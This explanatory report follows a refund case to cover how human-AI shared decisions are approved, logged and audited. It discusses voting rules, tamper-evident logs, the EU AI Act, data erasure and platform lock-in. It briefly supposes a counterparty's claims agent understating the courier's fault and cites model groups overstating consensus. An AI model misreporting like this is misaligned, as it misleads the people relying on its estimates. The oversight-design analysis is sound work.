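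Asking language models for probabilities doesn't solve this by itself. When Shi and colleagues had pairs of models work through a maze that each could only partly see, stating probabilities often worked no better than proposing moves. Correcting the probabilities based on how past estimates had turned out improved the results for every model they tested. An agent's "0.80" should therefore be corrected this way before Alice uses it, and a protocol could carry both the raw and the corrected number.

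The theory also assumes that both parties report what they believe. The courier's claims agent may have reason to understate the chance that the courier was at fault. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a person who consults several AI systems with different goals. She talks to each privately and may ask the others to criticize the most promising answer. A retailer could do the same with its own agent and the courier's.

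*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that agreement protocols treat the person and the AI as equals, although the person answers for the decision and can stop listening at any time. The paper proposes two requirements instead. When Alice lists the causes she considers plausible and the agent returns its own list, the agent should almost never drop the true cause if she listed it, and should usually add it if she missed it. The company sets how often the agent may fail at each requirement, and the algorithm keeps the lists as short as it can, since always listing every cause would be useless.

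If the discussion has several rounds, the company also decides what counts as Alice having had the right answer, such as mentioning it once or keeping it on her list for two rounds in a row. Noorani and colleagues tested the method with simulated medical cases and with people solving picture puzzles. The failure rates stayed near their targets, and changing the targets changed people's accuracy in the expected direction. The method seems to suit a reviewer better than agreement does, because Alice can still disagree when the discussion ends, but it too needs the true answer afterwards.

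### Bob, Carol and the rule for $120

The combined estimate doesn't give Alice authority to pay $120, however good it is. To authorize the payment, the company needs a rule about whose approval is enough. CHAP's `deliberation` profile has five such rules: any one person, everyone, a quorum, a weighted vote, and a weighted vote with a veto.

Suppose Bob, Carol and Dan each approve 20 per cent of the credits they should refuse, and refuse 10 per cent of the ones they should approve. If they judge independently, the rules give these results:

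| Rule | Who must approve | Bad credits paid | Good credits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Bob or Carol | 36% | 1% |
| Everyone | Bob and Carol | 4% | 19% |
| Quorum of two | Any two of Bob, Carol and Dan | 10% | 3% |
| Weighted vote, two points needed | Bob (two points), or Carol and Dan (one each) | 23% | 2% |
| Weighted vote with veto | Any two of the three, with one point each, unless Carol refuses | 7% | 11% |

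"Quorum" here means the number of approvals needed. In many organisations it means the number of people who have to take part, so a company should say which meaning it intends.

The best row depends on the credit. If approving a bad $120 credit loses the company $120 and blocking a good one loses it a customer worth $1,000, requiring both approvals could cost more than it saves. For a $50,000 payment, requiring both would probably be worth the cost. The cost rule for sending cases to Alice applies here too, with the group's error rates in place of hers.

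If Carol always copies Bob, the first two rows become identical, with 20 per cent of bad credits going through and 10 per cent of good ones rejected. Requiring both approvals would then still let through 20 per cent of bad credits, rather than 4 per cent. In the sample log, Bob votes before Carol, and Shahid and colleagues don't describe a way to hide his vote until she has voted. A company can have the software hide each vote until all are in. If Bob and Carol want to discuss the case, they can record a first vote, talk, and then vote again.

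The rule in that paper's credit example is `weighted_vote:2.0`. If Bob and Carol each have a weight of one, both must approve. If somebody later raises Bob's weight to two, he can approve alone, although the rule looks the same in the log. The log therefore has to include each voter's weight at the time of the vote.

Groups usually weight their members' opinions by rank, but when the opinions are independent, probability theory suggests weighting them by accuracy. Suppose good and bad loans are equally common, Bob is right 90 per cent of the time, and Carol and Dan are each right 70 per cent of the time. Bob judges a loan good and the other two judge it bad. Bob's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 that the loan is good, and the other two together give odds of 49 to 9 that it is bad, so the chance that it is good is still about 62 per cent. A majority vote would choose the less likely answer. Few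 companies have enough cases with known outcomes to set such weights, and senior staff may dislike being weighted by accuracy.

### A vote for the agent

Shahid and colleagues describe `deliberation` as a way for several people to decide, but a company could be tempted to give the third vote to an AI system instead of Dan. The system would be available at any hour. If it wrongly approves only 10 per cent of bad credits, and its mistakes are independent of Bob's and Carol's, a two-out-of-three rule would let through about 7 per cent of bad credits, compared with 10 per cent when Dan votes.

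If the voting agent also proposed the credit, it has in effect already voted yes, so any one person can complete the majority. The share of bad credits paid then rises to 36 per cent, the same as under "any one", even though the rule still requires two votes out of three. The four-eyes principle should apply to agents as it does to people.

Using another copy of the same model is only slightly better, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Three yes votes from one model should therefore count as one opinion. Discussion among the copies may hide these shared mistakes. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of language models replayed discussions that people had held and appeared more united than the people had been.

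Accuracy also isn't enough to decide who may make commitments on the company's behalf, because an agent can't be held accountable for a reckless approval as Bob can. Where a law requires two people to check a result, an AI system can't be one of them.

A sensible compromise is to let the AI system object but not approve. Bob and Carol would vote without seeing its opinion. If both approved and the system disagreed, the case would go to Dan, who would judge it without knowing why he had received it. This way, the system could add a person to the decision but never replace one. Dan would have some extra work, and customers whose credits were fine would sometimes wait longer.

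## Records: what must be kept and what they prove

Weeks after the $120 credit goes out, an auditor wants to check that Bob and Carol approved it before the payment. They may not remember, so the auditor has to rely on records the software made at the time, and needs a reason to believe nobody has edited them since.

### What an auditor needs to find out

Shahid and colleagues list eight questions that a reader should be able to answer from a CHAP log. The six below cover most of them and apply to any record of a shared decision.

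| Question | What the record needs | How the answer can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigned the task, and to whom? | Both identifiers and the time | Several people share one account |
| Which agent version acted? | The agent's version and the model behind it | The supplier changes the model but keeps the label |
| What evidence did the agent use? | A reference to each lookup and a copy of the response | The order record changes later |
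| Who reviewed the draft? | The reviewer, her answer and the version she answered | Only the final text survives |
| What changed, and why? | The difference and a reason | The reason is too vague to check |
| Under which policy? | The policy's version and a hash of its text | Somebody edits the policy without changing its version number |

The records should also show whether the agent was in shadow, trial or production mode, and whether anyone abstained or handed the case over. An outsider should be able to verify that nobody altered the log.

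A reference can stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. If the log contains only "order 7719", the auditor will see the order as it is today, which may include a replacement that hadn't shipped when the agent checked. CHAP's helper software stores hashes of the agent's request and the response. But a hash can only confirm a saved copy, so the company has to save the response too.

Records also have to outlast the dispute. In one of the CHAP paper's examples, the founder of a small software company uses an AI agent to draft replies to customers. A customer disputes a charge because the agent got the refund policy wrong. The founder still has the customer's email and the final reply, but the agent's draft exists only in the AI supplier's logs, which keep it for thirty days, and no record shows why the founder accepted it. With a log of every case, the founder could also have searched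 for the other customers who received the same wrong answer, seven in this example.

### The refund in ten entries

On a day when no server crashes, the log for the refund might look like this. The times and amounts are illustrative.

| No. | Time | Sender | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:10 | Supervisor | Assigns order 7719 to the support agent, version 3.2, under refund policy version 4 |
| 2 | 16:12 | Support agent | Submits a draft with a credit of $80 and the hash of the order lookup |
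| 3 | 16:12 | Coordinator | Asks Alice for a review, because $80 is above the agent's limit |
| 4 | 17:31 | Alice | Overrides the draft: $120, a warmer opening, "Goodwill adjustment" |
| 5 | 17:32 | Coordinator | Opens a vote in which both Bob and Carol must approve |
| 6 | 17:48 | Bob | Votes yes |
| 7 | 17:55 | Carol | Votes yes |
| 8 | 17:55 | Coordinator | Closes the vote as approved |
| 9 | 17:57 | Coordinator | Assigns the $120 payment to the second agent |
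| 10 | 17:58 | Second agent | Reports payment `pay-7719` and attaches the receipt |

The auditor can now see how $80 became $120. Entry 2 contains the agent's amount, entry 4 contains Alice's change and her reason, and entries 6 and 7 contain the approvals.

CHAP's log omits failed attempts because the coordinator adds only the messages it accepts. If Alice had tried to issue the $120 alone at 17:25, the coordinator would have rejected her message and the log would look the same. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping such errors "where appropriate" for debugging. An auditor would probably want them kept routinely, since repeated attempts to exceed a limit are a warning sign.

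### Changing $80 to $60

In an ordinary database, a manager could make Alice look careless by changing $80 to $60 in entry 2, so that she appears to have doubled the credit, and nobody would notice.

A hash chain makes the change visible. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint covers both its content and that earlier fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(content of entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

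Here are the first three entries, with short made-up fingerprints:

| Entry | Previous fingerprint it contains | Its own fingerprint | Its own fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5f1c | 5f1c |
| 2 | 5f1c | a83e | 19d4 |
| 3 | a83e | c702 | c702 |

The auditor's program recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets 19d4. Entry 3 still contains a83e, so the program reports a break between the two entries.

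The manager can repair the break by putting 19d4 into entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3, so entry 4 needs a repair as well, and so on up to entry 10. A computer can make all these repairs in a fraction of a second, leaving an unbroken chain. Only someone who kept the original last fingerprint can then detect the edit. The same is true if the manager deletes entries from the end, since the remaining ones still fit together. A hash chain is therefore of little use unless someone outside the manager's control regularly saves the latest fingerprint.

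Two programs must also compute the same fingerprint from the same entry, even if they order or space its fields differently. CHAP uses a published standard to put the data in one fixed form before hashing it.

CHAP's Core doesn't require a hash chain, so a company can comply with a plain ordered list of entries. If there is a chain, the coordinator must reject any message that doesn't contain the latest fingerprint, which stops an attacker from resending an old message. But if Bob and Carol vote at the same moment, the coordinator can accept only one vote, and the other person's software has to update the fingerprint and resend. A company could avoid this by letting the coordinator add the fingerprint, but then the voters' signatures wouldn't cover it.

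### What signatures add

A digital signature ties an entry to its sender. Alice's software signs her message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this message. CHAP's `security-signed` profile provides for such signatures.

If each signature also covers the previous fingerprint, the manager can no longer repair the chain alone. Putting $60 into entry 2 requires the support agent's key, and recomputing the later entries requires the keys of Alice, Bob, Carol, the coordinator and the second agent. If Alice's override includes the hash of the draft she changed, her signature also covers the $80.

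The CHAP paper illustrates the value of signed approvals with an advertising agency whose client disputes a tagline six months after approving it. The person who approved it has left, and the approval is an email that reads "looks great let's go". A signature over the hash of the final version would settle which tagline the client accepted.

Signatures also prevent a dishonest coordinator from forging a yes vote from Carol, but not from discarding her no vote. Shahid and colleagues reply that the sender keeps a copy. Carol's copy proves that she signed a no vote, but not that the coordinator received it, so the coordinator should return a signed acknowledgement of each message.

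Keys change when people get new phones or leave the company. In CHAP, the old key signs the message that introduces the new one, and nobody may re-sign earlier entries with the new key. An auditor checking a five-year-old approval therefore needs the public key from that time and a record of when the company revoked it. The signature method may also become too weak over such periods, a problem Shahid and colleagues leave for future versions.

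The protection also depends on who holds the keys. If a company creates everyone's keys and stores them on its own servers for convenience, an administrator with access to all of them can rewrite the log and sign every entry again.

### Logs outside the company

A company can guard against its own administrators by giving fingerprints to an outside organisation. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard way to do this, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust).

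The company signs a statement, such as "the last fingerprint of our refund log today is e41b", and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published admission rules. It then adds the statement to a log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed, and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

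The service can build such a receipt from a tree of fingerprints. It combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of eight, the receipt must include three other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. For a log of a million entries, it must include about 20.

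The refund desk could register just one fingerprint a day, since the latest fingerprint covers everything before it. No customer data would leave the company. But an administrator could still rewrite a day's entries until that night's registration. The auditor also couldn't answer the original question from a nightly receipt. The receipt shows only that Carol's vote existed by midnight, and the payment went out at 17:58, so a dishonest company could have added the vote that evening. To prove the order to an outsider, the company would have to register her vote before paying and compare the time on the receipt with the bank's record.

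| Protection | What the manager needs to pass off $60 as the original amount |
|---|---|
| Plain log | Access to entry 2 |
| Hash chain | Access to entries 2 to 10 |
| Hash chain and signatures | The same access, and the keys of everyone who sent those entries |
| All of these and an outside log | The same access and keys before registration, or the help of the outside service |

A dishonest service could show different histories to different people. SCITT requires a single history, and auditors can look for a second one by comparing receipts. Shahid and colleagues recommend using a service that the company doesn't run, since a company that signs its own receipts could issue conflicting ones.

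The Internet Engineering Task Force published the SCITT architecture on its standards track in June 2026. The architecture focuses on software supply chains, such as proving which components a program contains, but allows other uses. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) specifies the requests that programs send to a transparency service, and was still a draft in May. CHAP's own tests for its SCITT profile were unfinished in June. A refund desk would be early to adopt SCITT now, and doing so may not be worthwhile for $120 credits. Emailing the day's last fingerprint to the auditor would give much of the protection.

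### What a perfect log leaves open

Even with all four protections, entry 4 doesn't show that Alice read the draft. She answered 79 minutes after the request, but she may have spent almost all of that time on other cases.

The log also doesn't show that the evidence is true. If the courier's database wrongly lists the parcel as undamaged, the log preserves the mistake. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, which may be false, deliberately or by accident.

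A log also cannot rule out events that nobody recorded. Bob may have voted yes because Alice phoned him, and companies have no list of phone calls to compare with the log. An employee with access to the payment service could send a credit directly, and the chain would still have no break. Companies can detect this by comparing the log with the payment service's own list. If the service paid 503 credits last month and the log contains 500, somebody has to explain the other three.

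### Corrections and withdrawals

People make mistakes in logs, but nobody can fix an old entry in a hash chain without breaking the chain. In Okutomi's draft, corrections and withdrawals are therefore new entries, each with a `supersedes` field that identifies the earlier response it replaces.

Suppose Alice realises the next morning that "Goodwill adjustment" gives an auditor no useful information. She adds entry 11, a correction of entry 4, with the reason "Third broken parcel this year". The auditor can see both reasons, and that she wrote the better one a day later, after the money had gone. The auditor may find the later reason less convincing because of that timing, which is a good reason to keep the original.

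The effect of a withdrawal depends on when it arrives. If Carol withdraws her yes at 17:56, before the payment, the company should stop and ask her why. If she withdraws it the next day, the log shows that she changed her mind, but the approval was valid when the agent paid. The draft doesn't define how a withdrawal affects a vote, so the company's rule for the vote has to.

The `supersedes` field refers only to the author's own entries. If Alice has left the company, her manager can't correct her reason under her name, but can add a separate statement. This seems right, because otherwise the manager who wanted $60 in entry 2 could "correct" it. SCITT similarly lets an issuer replace its own earlier statement, while other issuers can only add their own statements, which may conflict with it.

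CHAP's rollback command likewise adds corrective entries and deletes nothing. The disadvantage is that a program has to read further to get the current answer. A monthly report that counts reasons from override entries alone would still list Alice's under "Goodwill adjustment".

### Describing origin and responsibility with PROV

The refund's history may be spread across separate logs in the help desk, the order database and the courier's system. PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for joining such records. It describes three kinds of things. An entity is something with an origin, such as the $80 draft. An activity is something that happens over time, such as Alice's review. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility, such as a person, an organisation or a program.

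In simplified notation, PROV could describe Alice's change, made through her assistant agent, as follows:

```
used(review, draft-80)
wasGeneratedBy(draft-120, review)
wasDerivedFrom(draft-120, draft-80)
wasAssociatedWith(review, alice, refund-policy-v4)
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant-agent, alice, review)
```

The review used the $80 draft and produced the $120 draft, which derives from the first. Alice took part in the review under version 4 of the refund policy, and the assistant agent acted for her. In PROV, a person who delegates keeps some responsibility for the result. Okutomi uses this idea to separate the participant from the actor, but keeps humans and agents as separate classes because PROV uses "agent" for both.

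PROV works well for tracing where something came from. If the courier later admits that its damage record was wrong, a program can follow the links to every refund that relied on it. CHAP's log has only a few such links, mainly for versions and citations, and its designers expect other software to derive a fuller graph from the log.

PROV is less useful for checking authority. The statement that connects Alice to the review would be the same whether she approved or rejected the draft, and the basic vocabulary has no term for her $100 limit. A company can add its own attributes for both, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them.

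### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk AI systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Four articles in the text adopted in 2024 bear directly on records of shared decisions:

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can automatically record events over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works |
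| 14 | Provider, when designing the system | People can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different one |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months on the same terms |

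A refund agent is probably not high-risk, since customer refunds aren't among the uses the Act lists. The list does include programs that assess whether a person can repay a loan, and, with some exceptions, software that assigns work according to employees' individual behaviour or monitors their performance. A company that used AI to decide when Alice was too tired for more cases might therefore have a high-risk system, even if the agent that drafts refunds isn't one.

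The most specific rules concern remote biometric identification, for example matching faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires the log to contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

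This minimum is narrower than the refund log. It includes who verified the match, but not their reasons, how long they looked or whether the second person already knew the first one's answer. Someone who approves a match without checking it leaves the same entry as someone who studies it. Articles 12 and 19 also don't require hash chains or signatures, so a company could comply with both articles and still have a log that an administrator can edit unnoticed.

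Six months may also be too short for some disputes. The CHAP paper describes an inspector who asks about a batch of medicine five months after its release, and a regulator who examines financial advice from several years earlier. Financial and medical rules often require longer retention, so a company should keep records until the last date on which someone may challenge the decision.

None of the four articles applies yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

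| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometric identification, employment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

### The logging standard

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes it meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and European Parliament Research lists the rest as still in development.

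ISO/IEC 24970 is the main international document on logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. National bodies voted on an earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June it had become a final draft, the last stage before publication.

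A European draft, EN 18229-1, applies more directly to the AI Act and refers to the international draft. Its topics, listed in VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, include choosing the events to log through risk management, events that deployers need for monitoring, and special rules for remote biometric identification. The European draft was out for comment in June, an earlier stage than the international draft had reached. A company building a log now can use both drafts as guidance, but neither gives it the legal presumption yet.

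### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. But a company can keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the customer probably can't have the record of the $120 payment erased while tax rules require it. The company may have no such reason, though, to keep a photograph of the broken parcel in her living room or a remark about her health in the complaint.

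If those details are in the log itself, deleting them breaks the hash chain, because nobody can recompute the entry's hash without the original text. The auditor then can't tell a lawful deletion from a forgery.

Shahid and colleagues advise companies to keep sensitive content out of permanent entries, but one of their examples doesn't follow this advice. A man reports a car accident to his insurer and mentions that he was driving to his mother's funeral. The agent's message creating the task contains the flag `recent_bereavement_in_household`, so the flag goes into the log. The insurer has a good reason to record the flag, since the claim then goes to a senior handler within four hours, but much less reason to keep it forever.

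The partial remedy is to store the content elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the log. Okutomi's entries have two fields for this, `content_ref` for the location and `content_digest` for the fingerprint. If the company deletes the content, the fingerprint stays in the log. The auditor can still verify the chain and see that the support agent submitted a draft at 16:12, but can't read the draft.

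Erasing personal data then also removes evidence. If everything is in one file, deleting the photograph also deletes the record of the $80, so it helps to store the parts separately. The company can delete the complaint and the photograph but keep the amount and Alice's reason if each part has its own fingerprint.

A fingerprint can also reveal the content it is supposed to hide. There are only 100,000 possible credits from one cent to $1,000, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. The usual defence is to add a long random number to the content before hashing it, keep that number with the content, and delete both together. Once both are deleted, guessing the content is no longer practical. Another option is to encrypt the content and later destroy the key. Even then, the fingerprint may count as personal data if other records link it to the customer,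 and copies may survive in backups or in the courier's system. Shahid and colleagues leave confidentiality and the conflict with erasure for a later version of CHAP.

Staff have privacy interests as well. Without any content, the refund log still shows when Alice worked, how quickly she answered and how often she disagreed with the agent. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs that hold a system to account can become a means of surveillance. They suggest layered logs, in which each reader gets only what they are entitled to know:

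| Reader | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The decision on her order and the reason | Other customers' cases |
| Auditor | Who approved what, when and under which policy | Usually the photograph |
| Agent's developer | Drafts and corrections | The customer's name |
| Alice's manager | Whether she stayed within her limit | Her minute-by-minute activity |

The tree of fingerprints suits this better than a simple chain. The company can prove to the customer that her decision is in the log by showing her that one entry and a few fingerprints. With the chain described above, she would need the content of every later entry to connect hers to the latest fingerprint, and those entries concern other people.

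The company can handle names the same way as content. The log could identify Alice by a random code, with the list of codes and names in a separate file under stricter access. The company would keep her entry in that file for as long as somebody might challenge her approvals, then delete it. If it deleted the entry too early, the auditor would have a valid signature and no way to find out whose it was.

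## How proprietary platforms bind a deployment

A company can buy its refund desk's agent, the software that pauses a refund for Alice's approval, and the storage for its records from one vendor. This saves a lot of programming. But if the vendor later doubles its price or withdraws the product, switching means moving the open cases and everything the company has learned about the agent to another system. Lock-in occurs when moving costs so much that the company stays on worse terms.

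How tightly a platform binds a customer depends on which parts of the deployment it holds. Microsoft Foundry Agent Service, a cloud platform for building and running agents, is a useful example because Microsoft documents the service's approval feature in detail.

### An approval in Microsoft Foundry

Suppose the support agent runs on Foundry and issues credits through a payment tool. The developer marks the tool as always requiring approval. When the agent tries to credit $80, the run ends without paying and returns a request with the tool's name and the values the agent wants to send. Under the pattern in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the program that called the agent then has to get a person's answer and pass it back in a new run. In the sample code in Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, the answer has three fields:

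```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_response",
  "approval_request_id": "request-7719",
  "approve": true
}
```

The sample has no field for a changed amount, so Alice is back to a plain yes or no.

Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, a guide for developers, points out that Foundry has no approver role and no built-in approval record. The company has to write both, as well as the time limit for an answer. The parts of the $80 approval therefore end up in different places:

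| Part | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Paused run | Conversation history on Foundry |
| Agent's working files | A Foundry session, for up to 30 days |
| Proof that Alice is Alice | Entra ID, Microsoft's login service |
| Rule that Alice may approve $80 | The company's own code |
| Deadline for her answer | The company's own code |
| Record of what she saw and decided | The company's own code, if somebody writes it |

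The items in the first two rows have different lifetimes. Microsoft's documentation, which Bertram quotes, says that a hosted agent "can pause indefinitely" for a reply because the conversation persists between turns. But Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* distinguishes the conversation, the history of messages and tool calls, from the session, the sandbox where the agent keeps its files. The platform shuts down an idle session's compute after 15 minutes and saves the files, but a session lasts 30 days at most. If Alice answered after five weeks, the agent might still have the conversation but not the spreadsheet it was working on.

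The company also has to choose where Foundry stores the conversations. The basic setup uses storage managed by Microsoft, while the standard setup uses the company's own database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Either way, Foundry keeps the conversations until someone deletes them. The standard setup gives the company control over its data, but the data is still in a Microsoft product and in Foundry's format. The choice can be hard to reverse. In its 2025 instructions, Microsoft listed as a limitation that this setting can't be updated.

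### Whose approval was it?

Foundry can check logins, but the login it checks may not be Alice's. By default, each caller sees only the sessions that belong to its own login, so if the help-desk program started the refund, the simplest design is for the same program to resume it with Alice's answer. Foundry then authenticates the program rather than Alice. This is the gap between actor and participant again, and the company's code has to make sure that the answer came from Alice.

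A shared key makes this worse. Foundry can accept a key instead of a login, and anyone with the key has full access whatever their role. Bertram therefore tells developers to turn keys off before building anything else. The old key may keep working for minutes or sometimes hours afterward, so the developer should test that Foundry rejects it.

Foundry's approval feature is less binding than one might expect because the parts most important to an auditor are in code that the company owns and could adapt for another platform. A sample application from Microsoft (2026) goes further by keeping the pending decision in its own records from the start. When the model asks to open an incident ticket, the application records the proposed action and who requested it under a new identifier, and returns only a preview.

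The drawback is that every customer writes this code differently, which is the problem CHAP is meant to solve.

### Other places to keep a paused run

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, a run pauses when a tool needs approval, and the developer later resumes it from the saved state, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains. Developers can convert that state to text and store it in their own database or queue, which lets their company control how long to keep it. But the state describes a run of OpenAI's library, so another vendor's software probably couldn't continue it.

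Cloudflare keeps pending approvals in its own Workflows product, where they can wait for months without an agent running. However, a pending approval can't be moved to another platform.

Microsoft (2026) has announced a setting in Copilot Studio, its low-code product for building agents, that makes a tool wait for approval. The request appears where people use the agent, such as a Teams chat, and the person can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. The feature was still in development in September. The company deploying the agent wouldn't have to build an approval screen, but Microsoft would control more of the approval process. Allowing an action for a whole session also needs care at a refund desk, because Alice's approval of an $80 credit could cover other credits she hasn't seen.

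In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services similarly advises its customers to log each approval with its time and the reviewer's identity.

### What the company has to move

The next table lists what the company would have to move if it left Foundry after two years, and what would be easier if it had used CHAP for the human decisions and MCP for the tools.

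| What must move | Where it is with Foundry | What the open protocols carry | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | Conversations and session files | Each task's owner, state and open question | Restart the agent's work, and ask again where an approval has lapsed |
| Roles | Entra logins, Azure permissions and the company's code | Who held which role in each task | Connect people to the new login system and grant permissions again |
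| Policies | The company's code | A reference to each policy and its version | Rewrite any check that depends on Foundry |
| Approval history | The company's database, if its code kept one | Drafts, answers, changes and reasons | Copy the evidence that the log only refers to |
| Connectors | MCP tools, with credentials stored in Foundry | The way an agent calls each tool | Enter the credentials again and test each tool |
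| Tuned thresholds | The company's code | The number, such as 0.85 | Find out what the number should be for the new agent |
| The agent itself | A definition in Foundry, or a program that Foundry runs | Almost nothing | Adapt it and test it |

An agent's permissions may not carry over even within Foundry. When a customer publishes a hosted agent, the agent gets its own identity, and Microsoft tells the customer to set up the agent's permissions again.

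Connectors are the strongest case for open protocols. Microsoft Foundry's Toolbox can bundle several tools behind one MCP address, which other vendors' agents can also use. A company could therefore replace its agent first and move its tools later, though it would still depend on Microsoft for the tools in the meantime.

MCP might even save some unfinished approvals. If the company keeps the payment service and replaces only the application, the new one could in principle resend the call with Alice's answer and the saved `requestState`. But that state should expire quickly, so this would help only with approvals from the past few minutes.

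The agent is harder to move. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Snapchat's owner, Snap, attributes lock-in to frameworks that mix the definition of an agent with the code that runs it. The paper suggests putting the definition in a separate file, which lists the agent's tools, limits, instructions and output format, so that any compatible program could run the agent. In its example, a company switches a support agent from the customer database Salesforce to a rival, HubSpot, by changing only the line that names the MCP server.

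That is probably too optimistic, because their own sample file also lists by name the tools an agent may use, and two vendors' connectors are unlikely to offer tools with the same names and behaviour. But editing a list is much less work than rewriting an agent.

Foundry offers something between the two. Hollan (2026), in *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*, describes agents that run on a loop managed by Microsoft, with definitions that developers can keep alongside their own code. The company has a copy of the definition but not of the loop. It can also write its own agent in a framework of its choice and have Foundry run it as a container, a standard package of the program and what it needs to run. This option, which Microsoft calls a hosted agent, takes more work at the start, but the company keeps a program that it could adapt to run elsewhere.

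### The same threshold with a different model

No protocol can carry over a model's behaviour. In the definition file from Cao and colleagues, a single line specifies the model, and anyone can change it in seconds. Everything the company learned about the old model's mistakes may then no longer apply.

Suppose the desk handles 1,000 drafts a week and skips review when confidence is at least 0.85. These numbers are illustrative:

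| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that skip review | 600 | 800 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 3% | 6% |
| Mistakes that reach customers each week | 18 | 48 |

The rule moved perfectly, and the number of unreviewed mistakes nearly tripled.

The company can find a new threshold with the shadow-mode test for new versions, which uses Alice's past decisions. The approval history is therefore more useful to export than the threshold of 0.85, which on its own would leave the company to start again. The company can find the new number in days if the exported cases include the customers' messages and the order records as the old agent saw them.

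The company can avoid part of the problem by keeping the same model, if the new platform offers it. The agent may still behave differently, because the software around the model also affects what it does. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, argue that this software is the main influence on the results a business gets. Their study doesn't isolate the software's effect, but it's a good reason to test the new platform even if the model is the same.

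### Investing first, bargaining afterwards

Economists call the danger here hold-up. One party makes an investment worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other then changes the terms.

Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models how a platform binds developers who build agents and offer them on it. Suppose an agent that handles customs claims costs $60,000 to build. It would bring in $100,000 on the platform but only $20,000 anywhere else, because the developer can't transfer its performance record and links to other agents. Once the developer has spent the money, the platform can raise its fees until the developer keeps just over $20,000. A developer who expects this doesn't build the agent, and the platform earns nothing from it.

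Now suppose the developer may take the agent's record to a rival, where the agent would earn $70,000. The platform then has to let the developer keep at least that much. The developer builds the agent and gains at least $10,000, and the platform gets up to $30,000. Making it easier to leave therefore benefits the platform.

In Xie's model, each developer chooses how much to invest instead of whether to build. The order of events is:

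1. The platform commits to a level of portability, p, from 0 (nothing may leave) to 1 (everything that can lawfully and technically leave may do so).
2. A rival platform announces how much of an imported record it will recognise.
3. The developers invest.
4. The platform sets its fees.
5. The developers stay, leave or use both platforms.

The platform can't commit to its fees in advance, because it may have good reasons to change them, such as higher computing costs or an unsafe agent. In step 4 it therefore leaves a developer only what the developer could earn by leaving, which is r for each unit of investment. Investing an amount e costs the developer ce²/2, where c is a constant, so the best choice is

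e = r/c

and a better exit leads directly to more investment. Developers still invest too little from society's point of view whenever

F′ + G′ > r

Here F′ is the direct value of one more unit of investment, and G′ is what that unit adds to the work of other agents on the platform. For example, a payment agent may earn little itself but let a purchasing agent complete its orders.

Starting from no portability, a small right to leave raises the platform's profit if

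N × Δ × e′ > N × r′ × e + C′ + T′ + (1 − v) × H′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of developers |
| Δ | F′ + G′ − r, the value of another unit of investment beyond what the developer keeps |
| e′ | How much each developer's investment rises with a little more portability |
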